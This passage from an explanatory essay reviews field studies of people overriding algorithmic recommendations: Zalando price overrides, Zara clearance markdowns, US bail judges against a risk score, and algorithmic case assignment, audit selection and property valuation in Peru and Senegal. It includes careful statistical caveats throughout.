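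Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30%, measured as a difference in logarithms, which is closer to 36% as an ordinary percentage. Unit sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%.

The profit figure is easy to misread. Huelden and colleagues divided the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss that the same products would have made with the overrides in place. When that base is small, a modest gain in euros becomes a huge percentage:

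| Profit with the override (invented figures) | Profit without it | Gain in euros | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.00 | €3.37 | €2.37 | 237% |
| −€1.00 | €1.37 | €2.37 | 237% |
| €1,000 | €1,500 | €500 | 50% |

The company would care most about the product in the last row, even though it has the smallest percentage.

The experiment produced an example of this problem. When the researchers split the products into halves by predicted margin difference, blocking the managers' overrides raised profit by 144% in the lower-ranked half and by 477% in the higher-ranked half. In money terms, however, the average gain from blocking was 58% smaller in the higher-ranked half, so the percentages don't show that the better-rated overrides did more damage. The 477% was large because the base was close to zero, and its margin of error was more than 700 percentage points in either direction. With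 the overrides in place, one of the two halves would have made a loss.

Even so, many of these overrides clearly reversed good advice, at least as measured by profit over 15 days. But that period is too short to show the later cost of unsold stock. Managers told the researchers that they often cut prices to clear products that were selling worse than expected. If Zalando blocks the discount and sells 65% fewer items, it keeps more stock that it may have to sell off later, perhaps even more cheaply.

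### Blocking every override

The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time, Zalando included the whole range and blocked every override in the treatment group, even those that looked good.

Across all products, profit fell by an estimated 3.6% and revenue by 3.7%, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues write in their introduction that blocking all overrides reduced revenue. That is true of the products whose prices managers had tried to change, which were only about 7% of the total. For those products, the results depended heavily on the ranking:

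| Effect of blocking overrides | All overrides | Lower-ranked half | Higher-ranked half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +14% | +14% | +14% |
| Items sold | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | −13% | +11% | −32% |

The only statistically significant change in profit was the 32% fall in the higher-ranked half, so the managers' discounts on these products had raised profit on average. The results differed because customers were much more responsive to the discounts in the higher-ranked half. Blocking the overrides raised prices by the same amount in both halves.

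The gap in profit between the two halves was 43 percentage points. The researchers didn't report a direct test of this gap, but if the two estimates are independent, its margin of error is about 29 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result for the lower-ranked half is harder to reconcile with the smaller experiment. Blocking overrides for the bottom half of the ranking raised profit by 237% in the smaller experiment, but by a statistically insignificant 11% in the larger one. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the larger experiment had too few of these products to detect the effect. But its margin of error runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 30%, so a lack of data can't explain the whole difference. The managers' discounts were smaller in the larger experiment, since blocking them raised prices by only 14%. The two profit percentages also have different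 bases, and the smaller experiment included products that would have made a loss.

Both experiments are evidence that the ranking separates better overrides from worse ones. They are much weaker evidence of how much money a retailer would gain by using the ranking to decide which overrides to block.

### Fashion knowledge and uniform discounts

Category managers follow fashion closely and may notice that shoppers have lost interest in a style before the sales data show it. Trends can change quickly and are hard to quantify for a model. Managers also choose to override the prices they think they can improve, so their overrides should be better than the prices they would set for a random set of products.

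Category managers always propose the same discount in every country. Suppose a raincoat sells well in Sweden but poorly in Italy, and the algorithm discounts it by 10% in Sweden and 40% in Italy. A manager who notices the unsold coats in Italy and orders 50% off everywhere may be right about Italy, but she also gives Swedish shoppers a large discount on a coat that many of them would have bought anyway.

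In both experiments, blocking managers' overrides made discounts vary more between countries. This confirms that the managers' prices were more uniform than the algorithm's, but it doesn't prove that uniformity caused the losses. A better test would let some managers set a different discount in each country. Setting separate discounts is a lot of work for someone responsible for tens of thousands of products, which is one reason managers set uniform ones.

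Interviews at Zalando suggested another reason for the overrides. Some category managers distrusted the algorithm's prices because they couldn't see how it had reached them. Huelden and colleagues didn't measure how many overrides this explained.

The good overrides are also puzzling. The algorithm normally chooses the price with the best forecast, so a manager's price should usually have a worse one. A manager's price is most likely to have a better forecast when a company limit has stopped the algorithm from choosing it. For example, the forecast for a pair of sandals in September might be best with 50% off, but the limit on weekly changes allows the algorithm to take off only 20%, while a manager can go straight to 50%.

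Huelden and colleagues believe this helps explain why some overrides did well. Zalando sets limits because it doesn't fully trust its forecasts, and a manager who independently arrives at a similar price gives it a reason to go beyond them. If so, part of the benefit may have come from exceeding the limits, and Zalando could have gained some of it by relaxing them. The experiments can't separate this effect from the benefit of the managers' knowledge of fashion.

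The forecasts behind the ranking may also be unreliable when a manager proposes an unusual price. In *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*, a talk about Zalando's pricing, Gouttes (2024) pointed out that the company never discounts its bestsellers heavily but often does so with products that sell badly. Its data therefore contain no examples of a bestseller at half price, another case of selectively observed outcomes, so the model has to extrapolate from products that few people wanted.

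Three of the Zalando paper's four authors worked for the company. The fourth, Tobias Werner, gave only academic affiliations in the paper, but his profile (*Dr. Tobias Werner*) at DICE, the Düsseldorf research institute that published it, also lists him as an AI research fellow at Zalando since August 2022. Researchers without such ties would have struggled to block overrides of live prices on this scale. Blocking every override failed to raise profits, so the results are not an advertisement for the company's algorithm. But the paper gives its profit results only as relative changes, so readers can't judge how much money was at stake. It appeared in March 2024 in a series for work in progress, and there seems to be no later version.

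Zalando has since changed how people and software share the work. Huelden writes in *Portfolio*, his personal website, that he used the findings to build a filter for managers' discounts that lets prices differ between markets. Gouttes described a newer design in which pricing managers steer the software through one setting per country that balances current revenue against later profit. She argued that managers will always need some influence because they are responsible for the financial targets, and because the data leave out events such as a competitor's aggressive sale or a European football championship.

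*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports further tests at Zalando, covering 6.2 million articles in sales events. Algorithmic pricing earned about 6% more profit than manual pricing, and the company now uses the algorithm in its sales campaigns. This result is consistent with the finding that some overrides are valuable, because a manager who prices a whole sale worse than an algorithm can still improve a few of the algorithm's prices.

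### Markdown recommendations at Zara

Managers at the Spanish fashion chain Zara rejected recommendations far more often than managers at Zalando did. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied how Zara's managers responded to a tool that recommended prices for end-of-season clearance sales.

These sales usually last 10 to 12 weeks. In each country, a manager decides every week which prices to cut. Items of the same kind that had the same price during the season, such as all the basic tops at €19.95, form one price category and get the same markdown. If the manager cuts a category's price to that of a cheaper category, the two merge for the rest of the sale.

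Before Zara had the tool, its managers worked from a weekly report on stock and sales, which showed how long each category would take to sell out at its current rate. If 600 shirts remained and Zara was selling 100 a week, they would last six weeks. With only four weeks of the sale left, a manager would normally cut the price. Managers also cut prices to merge categories, which left them fewer decisions to make the following week.

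This approach clears the shelves, but it can earn less. Suppose 100 jackets are left. Zara would sell 60 of them at €40, taking in €2,400, or all 100 at €20, taking in €2,000. The higher price earns €400 more, before counting anything Zara gets for the 40 unsold jackets.

The new tool forecast demand and recommended prices to maximize revenue. In a pilot in two countries in 2008, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara still gave country managers the final decision because it thought human oversight was important. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca give examples of what can go wrong without it, including a textbook that pricing software listed for $23 million and a fault that priced thousands of products at one penny.

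Zara expected its managers to follow the tool voluntarily, partly because they earned more when revenue rose. In the countries where Zara owned the shops, managers had to use the tool but could override it. In franchise countries, they didn't have to use it at all. In the winter 2010 sale, both groups rejected a large share of its recommendations:

| Type of country | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
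|---|---|---|---|
| Zara owned the shops | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchise | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut a price when the tool recommended leaving it alone. Across all countries, the median recommended markdown was zero, while managers' median markdown was about 20%.

The share of recommendations that managers followed may overstate the tool's influence, because some managers may already have chosen the recommended price. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca couldn't tell how often this happened.

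Zalando's managers changed only about 7% of prices. They may have intervened less than Zara's partly because Zalando's algorithm set the price unless a manager changed it, while a country manager at Zara had to decide on each one. But the companies differed in many other ways, including the number of products each manager had to handle.

### Why Zara's managers cut prices anyway

Managers were more likely to override the tool when a category would take longer to sell out. Each extra week raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point in both types of country, and the overrides were also larger. This is consistent with managers still trying to clear their stock.

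It also makes private information a less likely explanation. The tool's recommendations already took stock and sales figures into account, so a manager who cut a price because too many shirts were left was not adding new information. She might have known something else, such as that a local competitor had just started selling similar shirts. But such facts would be unlikely to keep turning up wherever the old rule called for a price cut.

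Workload affected overrides differently in the two types of country. Where Zara owned the shops, each additional price category in a product group raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points. Managers there seem to have gone back to merging categories to simplify their work. In franchise countries, each additional category lowered the chance by 1.5 points, although this evidence was weaker. These managers may have been glad to let the tool handle the more complicated cases.

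Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest the setting could explain the contrast. The managers responsible for Zara's own shops all worked at its headquarters in Spain, where they could compare themselves with one another and may have felt they had to prove their worth. Franchise managers worked separately. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers had no direct evidence of what either group was thinking.

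They describe the general pattern as status quo bias, a preference for familiar ways of doing things. Zara had unintentionally encouraged it by modelling the tool's screen on the old weekly report. Stock levels and sell-out times were still prominent, while revenue, which the tool was meant to maximise, was harder to see.

The study measured whether managers followed the tool, not how much revenue each override gained or lost, so it doesn't show what share of the overrides corrected the tool's errors. The argument that many of them reversed good advice depends on the 2008 pilot and on how closely the overrides matched the old rule.

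### Changes that raised adherence

In summer 2011, Zara tried to draw managers' attention to revenue by adding a score to the screen. The score was the revenue from the sale so far as a percentage of the initial stock's value at full price. If a manager started with clothes worth €100,000 and had taken in €45,000, her score was 45. Adding the score had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the tool's recommendations.

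In summer 2012, Zara also began showing managers their score from the same week of the previous year. This gave each manager a benchmark, so one who scored 45 could tell she was behind if she had scored 52 a year earlier. After this change, franchise managers followed the tool about 9.5 percentage points more often, compared with managers in countries where Zara owned the shops.

Adherence rose most among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least, by about 15 points in the lowest quarter of managers and 5.5 points in the next. It didn't change in the third, and it fell by almost 5 points in the quarter that had followed the tool most. Some of this pattern could have appeared without any change to the screen, because people with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to have a more ordinary one in the next. But that wouldn't explain the rise in average adherence.

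Zara changed the screen for everyone at the same time, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. The comparison group, the managers responsible for Zara's own shops, also saw the new screen and had helped design it. The true effect on franchise managers was larger than 9.5 points if the new screen also made the comparison group follow the tool more often, but smaller if franchise managers were catching up for some other reason.

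By winter 2013, clearance revenue had risen relative to the value of the initial stock, and the franchise countries had largely caught up with the others. The new screen may explain only part of the improvement, because managers also had three more years to get used to the tool. On average, they still rejected more than 30% of the tool's recommendations.

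## Judges who depart from bail recommendations

A study of bail decisions offers unusually good evidence on whether some people are reliably better than others at overriding an algorithm, a question that studies of shops and offices mostly leave open. Unlike managers, judges answer to the law rather than to an employer.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The main results are the same as in their 2023 working paper, which covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020.

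### The bail decision

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. She can release him outright, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, set money bail or detain him. Judges in this city are legally required to release most defendants while keeping "pretrial misconduct" (missed court dates and new arrests) low. They may not consider guilt or punishment at this stage, so they have fewer competing goals than a restaurant inspector.

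The judge receives a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm calculates each score by adding points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommends detention for anyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. The report also includes facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless, and any warnings from the court's pretrial staff. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes.

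Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. The two kinds of override nearly cancelled out, so judges released 83% of defendants, about the same share as the algorithm recommended. Release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, which shows that judges did pay attention to the advice.

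### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

Researchers can observe misconduct only among the defendants whom a judge released. If they guess how the detained defendants would have behaved, their estimate of the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could range from 0% to 98%, depending on the guess.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using differences between judges. The court assigned cases more or less at random among judges who worked similar shifts, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. But some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. The lenient judges' records therefore show what happens when defendants a stricter judge would have detained are released.

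In an invented example, Judge A sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 128 (16%) commit misconduct. An algorithm that released the same number would choose the 800 defendants with the lowest risk scores. Judge A detained some of those 800, so her own records can't show how all of them would have behaved, but other judges' decisions about similar low-scoring defendants can help:

| Judge | Share of low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
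|---|---|---|
| Judge B | 80% | 12% |
| Judge C | 90% | 13% |
| Imaginary judge who releases them all | 100% | 14% (estimated) |

The last row extends the trend from Judges B and C. A judge who releases every low-scoring defendant isn't choosing among them, so her skill makes no difference, and 14% is the estimated misconduct rate for the whole group. Following the algorithm would have led to 112 cases of misconduct among 800 releases, 16 fewer than Judge A had.

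The comparison gives the algorithm the same number of releases as the judge because a strict judge could otherwise look skilled just by releasing few people. Each person she detains against the algorithm's ranking is therefore matched by one she releases against it. These swaps reduce misconduct only if the people she detains are riskier than those she releases in their place.

Angelova and colleagues drew such a line through the results of all 62 judges for each of a range of risk scores. The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction up to 100%, which is fairly safe for low-risk defendants because at least one judge generally released all of them. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

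### How much worse most judges did

In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, on average 2.4 percentage points more than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automated decisions would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

Angelova and colleagues also found that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people by lottery. This result is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Its margin of error runs from about 42% to 97% of judges, compared with 78% to 100% for the share who did worse than the algorithm. The algorithm is also only slightly better than a lottery. The estimated misconduct rate is 13.8% if judges release everyone the algorithm recommends and 14.7% if they release people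 at random, so a judge who does one percentage point worse than the algorithm also does worse than the lottery.

Money bail may explain much of the judges' poor performance against the lottery. A defendant usually has to pay 10% of the bail amount to get out, and the report doesn't include how much he can afford. A judge who sets bail at $5,000 may expect a low-risk defendant to pay $500, but if he can't, he stays in jail and she appears in the data as having overridden the algorithm. In a December 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues counted only releases without money bail. Nearly all judges still did worse than the algorithm, but only 8% did worse than a lottery. The researchers treat this result as suggestive because they couldn't tell whether a judge who set bail wanted the defendant to go free.

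The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The results for individual judges were too imprecise to identify this 10% with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues classed judges as weaker if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and as stronger otherwise. Compared with the algorithm, misconduct was 3.5 percentage points higher for the weaker judges and 1.5 points lower for the stronger ones. These averages imply that the stronger judges handled roughly a fifth of the cases, so the group probably includes some who didn't beat the algorithm.

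Angelova and colleagues also compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were more likely to be in this group. The less accurate judges therefore don't seem to have given up accuracy for racial equality.

Some judges will look good by luck, so Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge's defendants had an estimated misconduct rate one point higher than the algorithm's in the earlier half, their rate was about 0.7 points higher in the later half. The margin of error is wide, but luck alone would not have made the difference persist.

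### What the stronger judges did differently

The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones. In the hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues, by contrast, managers who made more exceptions got worse results. If the pattern among judges is common, an employer can't find its best overriders by looking for the people who override least.

Angelova and colleagues found that a judge's experience, gender, race, political party and having a law degree did not predict skill either. The only clear difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges. An article in Inquest describes a related study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments, which measured how strict judges were rather than how well they chose. Judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention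 than judges with neither background.

Both groups of judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was already on probation or parole than one with the same risk score who was not. To see what else influenced the judges, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The model captured the judges' usual habits but not whatever else had influenced them in a particular case. The stronger judges made better decisions than the model of their group, while the weaker judges made worse ones and would have done better by following their own usual habits more consistently.

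Some of the weaker judges' mistakes involved private information. Compared with the stronger judges, they were less likely to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people despite warnings from pretrial staff, even though those warnings did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also seem to have overreacted to alarming cases. Angelova and colleagues found that after a weaker judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, her release rate for other defendants fell by about 5.6 percentage points over her next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate barely changed. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct did not noticeably fall, which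 suggests that the extra detentions were mostly reversals of good advice.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances when deciding whether to set money bail. The weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic facts, especially race. The sample is small, and people don't always know what influences them.

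Angelova and colleagues coded what facts they could from the reports, including the private information, but these explained only about 1 point of the weaker judges' 3.5-point disadvantage and almost none of the stronger judges' advantage. This is puzzling, because judges mostly decided from those same reports. The stronger judges may have interpreted the details in ways the coding didn't capture.

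The stronger judges may also have reduced misconduct, not just predicted it. They were about 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If these conditions helped defendants turn up to court and stay out of trouble, some of the judges' advantage came from the conditions they set rather than from their choice of whom to release. That would still be a good reason to value those judges, but it would not show that they were better than the algorithm at judging risk.

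Evidence from parole makes this more plausible. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parole officers in Georgia who could override an algorithm's recommended level of supervision. They focused on 8,352 people whose risk scores were near the cut-off between two levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than recommended, fewer parolees were rearrested within three years. Choosing lighter supervision had no significant effect on rearrests, so those overrides may have saved staff time without leading to many more rearrests.

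These results are more favourable to overrides than the bail study's, but they don't show that the officers chose the right people. Closer supervision might have helped just as much if the officers had picked parolees at random. Powell also worked for the state department that supervised the parolees.

### Blame and public scrutiny

A judge may also follow or reject advice because of how a mistake would look. In a 2025 study of bail in Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to choose a lenient option in borderline cases. One explanation is that the recommendation shields a judge from some of the blame if the defendant then commits a crime. If so, judges may make some harsh overrides more out of fear of blame than because of what they know about the defendant.

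Greater scrutiny doesn't seem to make judges better at using an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

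### Whether a court could pick out the skilled judges

Some judges may deserve to keep the power to override even though overrides make outcomes worse on average. If the algorithm had replaced only the weaker judges' choices, misconduct would have fallen by about 2.7 percentage points, by a rough calculation from the group averages, compared with 2.4 points if it had replaced every judge's choices. Letting the stronger judges keep their discretion therefore adds only about 0.3 points, and even that may be optimistic, because the same cases were used both to sort the judges and to measure them.

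The court would also need many cases to tell stronger judges from weaker ones. The average judge in the study heard about 610 cases in three and a half years and released about 500 defendants. If 15% of those defendants commit misconduct, the margin of error on her misconduct rate is about 3 percentage points either way, twice the stronger judges' average advantage. Reducing it to 1.5 points would take about 2,200 released defendants, or roughly 15 years at her pace. Full-time bail judges would reach that number sooner, but a manager who makes 20 hires a year would not reach it in a career.

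Judges must also agree on what counts as a good result. Bail is an unusually easy case because the law sets one narrow goal. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to serious offences, but they warn that their method suits sentencing less well because judges there may consider aims other than risk. Even in bail, new arrests are an imperfect measure of new crimes because they depend partly on where the police look.

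The estimate that one judge in ten beats the algorithm comes from a single city, where the algorithm was a simple points system. When Angelova and colleagues compared the same judges with a more sophisticated model, the share who did better fell to about one in twenty. It is unclear how common judges who beat the algorithm are elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal courts and found high override rates but limited evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

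## Public agencies that took the decision away from officials

The bail researchers could only estimate the effects of letting an algorithm decide alone, but public agencies in Peru and Senegal have tried it. In three field experiments, an algorithm made a choice that officials normally made, while other officials kept making it themselves. One algorithm assigned legal cases to staff, another picked firms for tax audits, and a third valued buildings for a property tax.

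The experiments compare officials' choices with an algorithm's, so they show how much officials' knowledge is worth. They don't test what happens when officials can override an algorithm's recommendation. Officials' skill at choosing from scratch may not predict their skill at overriding, since a poor chooser may still notice an algorithm's worst mistakes and a good one may override it at the wrong times.

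### Assigning legal cases in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, penalises firms that break environmental rules. Its legal analysts draft the charges against a firm, then a report on whether the firm is responsible, and then the final decision. The agency has nine months to finish after notifying the firm of the charges, or up to twelve with an extension. If it misses the deadline, it has to drop the case.

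Team leaders traditionally decided which analyst handled each case, and some analysts ended up with much more work than others. In 2023, the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts to clear a large backlog and developed an algorithm to share out the cases. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes how the algorithm grouped the cases by economic sector and urgency, shuffled them at random and dealt them out evenly among each sector's analysts. It then worked out which cases each analyst had time for (a knapsack problem) and gave each case a start and end date. The agency ran the process on 100 random shuffles and kept the result with the most cases due to finish by the end of the year.

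The algorithm based the time it allowed for a case on the sector and the case's complexity, regardless of who would handle it. Its lists therefore matched cases to people almost at random.

The experiment covered 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Managers assigned 572 cases to 39 of the analysts, and the algorithm assigned 833 cases to the other 56. To keep the comparison fair, the algorithm first made a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists for analysts in the managers' group and asked managers to assign those cases as they saw fit.

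By the end of December 2023, analysts had finished 44% of the cases assigned by managers and 38% of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm lowered timely completion by about 5 percentage points, from a base of around 40%. Before the experiment, they had registered a prediction that the algorithm would raise it.

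The evidence for this drop is only suggestive. The margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without most of the adjustments, the estimate is similar but the margin grows to about 9 points. When the researchers randomly relabelled the analysts 1,000 times, about 7% of the trials produced a gap at least as large.

Careless work by analysts doesn't seem to explain why the managers' cases finished sooner. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, although these figures cover only cases that had reached an outcome.

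### How managers matched cases to people

Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. In the managers' group, cases held by analysts with above-average experience were about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than other analysts' cases. In the algorithm's group, the difference was 3 points, small enough to be due to chance.

An invented example shows why this could matter. An experienced analyst needs 20 days for a complex case and 10 for a simple one, while a new analyst needs 50 and 12. They have 40 days to finish two cases of each type. If each analyst takes one complex and one simple case, the new analyst can't finish her complex case in time. If the experienced analyst takes both complex cases and the new analyst takes both simple ones, they finish all four.

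The results roughly fit this explanation. The algorithm's group did almost as well as the managers' group on simpler cases but was about 9 points behind on complex ones. However, this difference between simple and complex cases was only marginally significant, and it was smaller and not significant in another version of the analysis. Ferreira and Cermeño León also don't report whether experienced analysts were quicker with complex cases, which the explanation depends on.

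The paper attributes the managers' success to knowledge that is hard to put into a database, such as who writes well or stays reliable under pressure. But the agency's records already included each analyst's years of experience, so a programmer could have written the algorithm to send complex cases to experienced analysts. And more than 60% of the analysts had joined that year, so managers can't have known many of them for long.

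Timing may have helped the managers too. The agency ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, and later gave the finished lists to whoever arrived. The agency also gave the managers fewer analysts than usual to find cases for, so they may have taken more care over each assignment. Ferreira and Cermeño León warn that this could exaggerate the benefit of leaving assignments to managers.

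One of the algorithm's main purposes was to share out work evenly, but this brought no visible benefit. The algorithm didn't help more in teams whose managers distributed cases unequally, as it should have if uneven workloads had been holding analysts back. Analysts in those teams finished more cases on time than analysts elsewhere.

### Suggested dates

The Peruvian experiment also tested the algorithm's completion dates as suggestions, which analysts on randomly selected cases could see but didn't have to follow. Showing the dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, again with a margin of error that just includes zero.

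The gain was about 5 points for cases managers had assigned and close to zero for those the algorithm had assigned. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that the dates work best alongside a manager's judgement. Their conclusion is plausible, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

The dates may also have changed which cases analysts finished rather than how many. An analyst with 15 cases might do the dated ones first and leave the others until January. Analysts in the managers' group who had more dated cases finished a larger share of their work overall. But managers chose who received those cases and may have given more of them to people who were already well organised.

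### Choosing firms for tax audits in Senegal

Senegal's tax inspectors normally have wide discretion over which firms to audit. They may have private information about a firm, but they can also misjudge firms, treat some unfairly or take bribes. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018), in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, registered a plan to compare the inspectors' choices with selections based on a risk score.

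The score combined firms' tax declarations with customs records and data on public contracts. It gave a firm points for two kinds of warning sign: discrepancies, such as reporting lower sales than other sources showed, and anomalies, such as an unusually low profit rate for its size and sector.

Inspectors proposed their firms without knowing about the algorithm. The algorithm then picked about as many firms, taking those with the highest risk scores. For full audits, which teams carry out, the tax authority picked 166 firms and the algorithm 167, but only 16 firms were on both lists. For the shorter audits that inspectors do alone, *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018) reported an average risk score of 33 for the inspectors' choices and 95 for the algorithm's.

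Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, found that audits chosen by the algorithm detected 47% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors and were less cost-effective, which suggests that the algorithm's score was a poor guide to evasion. Officials were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits. The algorithm did not reduce corruption either, though reducing it is one of the main arguments for taking such choices away from officials.

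The size of the gap in detected evasion is much less certain than its direction, because it has changed a great deal between versions of the research:

| Version | Algorithm's audits: chance of taking place | Algorithm's audits: evasion detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 summary | Lower | Similar amount |
| 2025 paper, original abstract | 18 points lower | 89% less |
| 2025 paper, revised abstract | 17 points lower | 47% less |

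Brockmeyer's 2024 summary, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, also reported that the algorithm's audits were faster. The 89% figure appears in the abstract that Bachas and colleagues published through CEPR, a European network of economists, and in the World Bank's original abstract of the same paper. The World Bank later changed the figure in its abstract to 47%. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), which contains the study's computer code, also gives 47%.

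The 47% figure is better to use because it is more recent and others have checked its code. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who reviewed the study for the World Bank, reran the code on the confidential tax data and reproduced every table and figure in the main paper. This shows that the published numbers follow from the data and code, although it can't show that the researchers chose the best method.

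None of the abstracts explains the revision. It may reflect a change in how the researchers measured evasion. Their registered plan lists several measures, including the inverse hyperbolic sine, which resembles a logarithm but can handle audits that find nothing. Percentages calculated this way can depend heavily on the unit of currency. Suppose 60 of the inspectors' 100 audits each uncover 10 million francs, 45 of the algorithm's 100 audits do the same, and the rest find nothing. The algorithm's average is 25% lower, but the percentage calculated from the transformed amounts is 92% lower if they are measured in francs and 36% lower if they are measured in millions of francs.

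### Audits that never took place

The gap in the number of completed audits was almost the same in both versions of the 2025 paper, and it may account for part of the gap in evasion found. In another invented example, officials carry out 70 of the 100 audits chosen by inspectors but only 53 of the 100 chosen by the algorithm. If every completed audit finds the same amount, the algorithm's audits uncover 24% less in total, only because officials completed fewer of them. For the total to be 47% lower, the algorithm's completed audits would also have to find about 30% less on average.

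Officials had some opportunity to put off audits they didn't want to do. The tax authority scheduled full audits according to case difficulty and available staff. The researchers suggested alternating between the two lists but couldn't require it. For short audits, the researchers gave each inspector a random order so that nobody could start with the cases they preferred. An inspector who ran out of time or lost interest could presumably still leave an audit unfinished.

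The tax authority gave the algorithm formal authority over half the audit programme, but inspectors kept some real authority over what happened. An inspector who quietly skipped an audit because she thought it pointless was in effect overriding the algorithm. But inspectors may also have skipped audits for practical reasons, such as being unable to find the firm. According to Brockmeyer's 2024 summary, the firms' observable characteristics did not explain why fewer of the algorithm's audits took place. The International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation that works on economic growth in poorer countries, identifies carrying out these audits as the main bottleneck.

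The results of the skipped audits are unknown, so this is another case of selectively observed outcomes. The completed audits overstate the algorithm's performance if inspectors skipped the least promising firms, but understate it if they skipped difficult firms that were hiding the most.

Even when an audit is completed, its result depends on what the inspector knew at the start as well as on which firm was chosen. An inspector who proposed a firm probably has a theory about what it is hiding and knows where to look, but she may have less idea of what is wrong at a firm the algorithm chose. The researchers tried to reduce this difference by telling inspectors the three main warning signs for each firm the algorithm chose for a full audit. For short audits, they randomly varied whether inspectors received the warning signs, the warning signs plus the firm's tax data, or neither.

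### Valuing properties in Dakar

The other Senegalese experiment concerned the property tax in Dakar, the capital. The tax depends on a property's annual rental value, the rent it earns or would earn on the open market. The government has little information about rents because most rental agreements are informal, and only about 15% of owners in the study areas were on the tax register. It has usually relied on an official to visit each property it registers and estimate the value.

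In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods with more than 41,600 properties into two equal groups during a census from 2021 to 2023. Officials valued properties in one group using their own judgement. In the other group, they recorded each property's features, and an algorithm combined these with satellite images to predict its value. According to a World Bank blog post about an earlier version of the study, there were 18 recorded features and 268 officials. The researchers also valued the second group's properties with a simpler algorithm that used only location and built area and needed no input from officials.

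To find out which method was most accurate, the researchers had certified real estate assessors value 2,289 of the properties. These assessors have more training and higher pay than the officials, and the government would use them for every property if it could afford to. The researchers measured error as the absolute difference between each property's value on the tax roll and the assessor's value.

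The algorithm that used the officials' records reduced this error by 45% compared with the officials' estimates, and the simpler algorithm reduced it by 56%. If an official valued a house at 1.2 million francs and the assessor at 2 million, the error would be 800,000 francs. Reductions of that size would cut it to 440,000 and about 350,000 francs, respectively.

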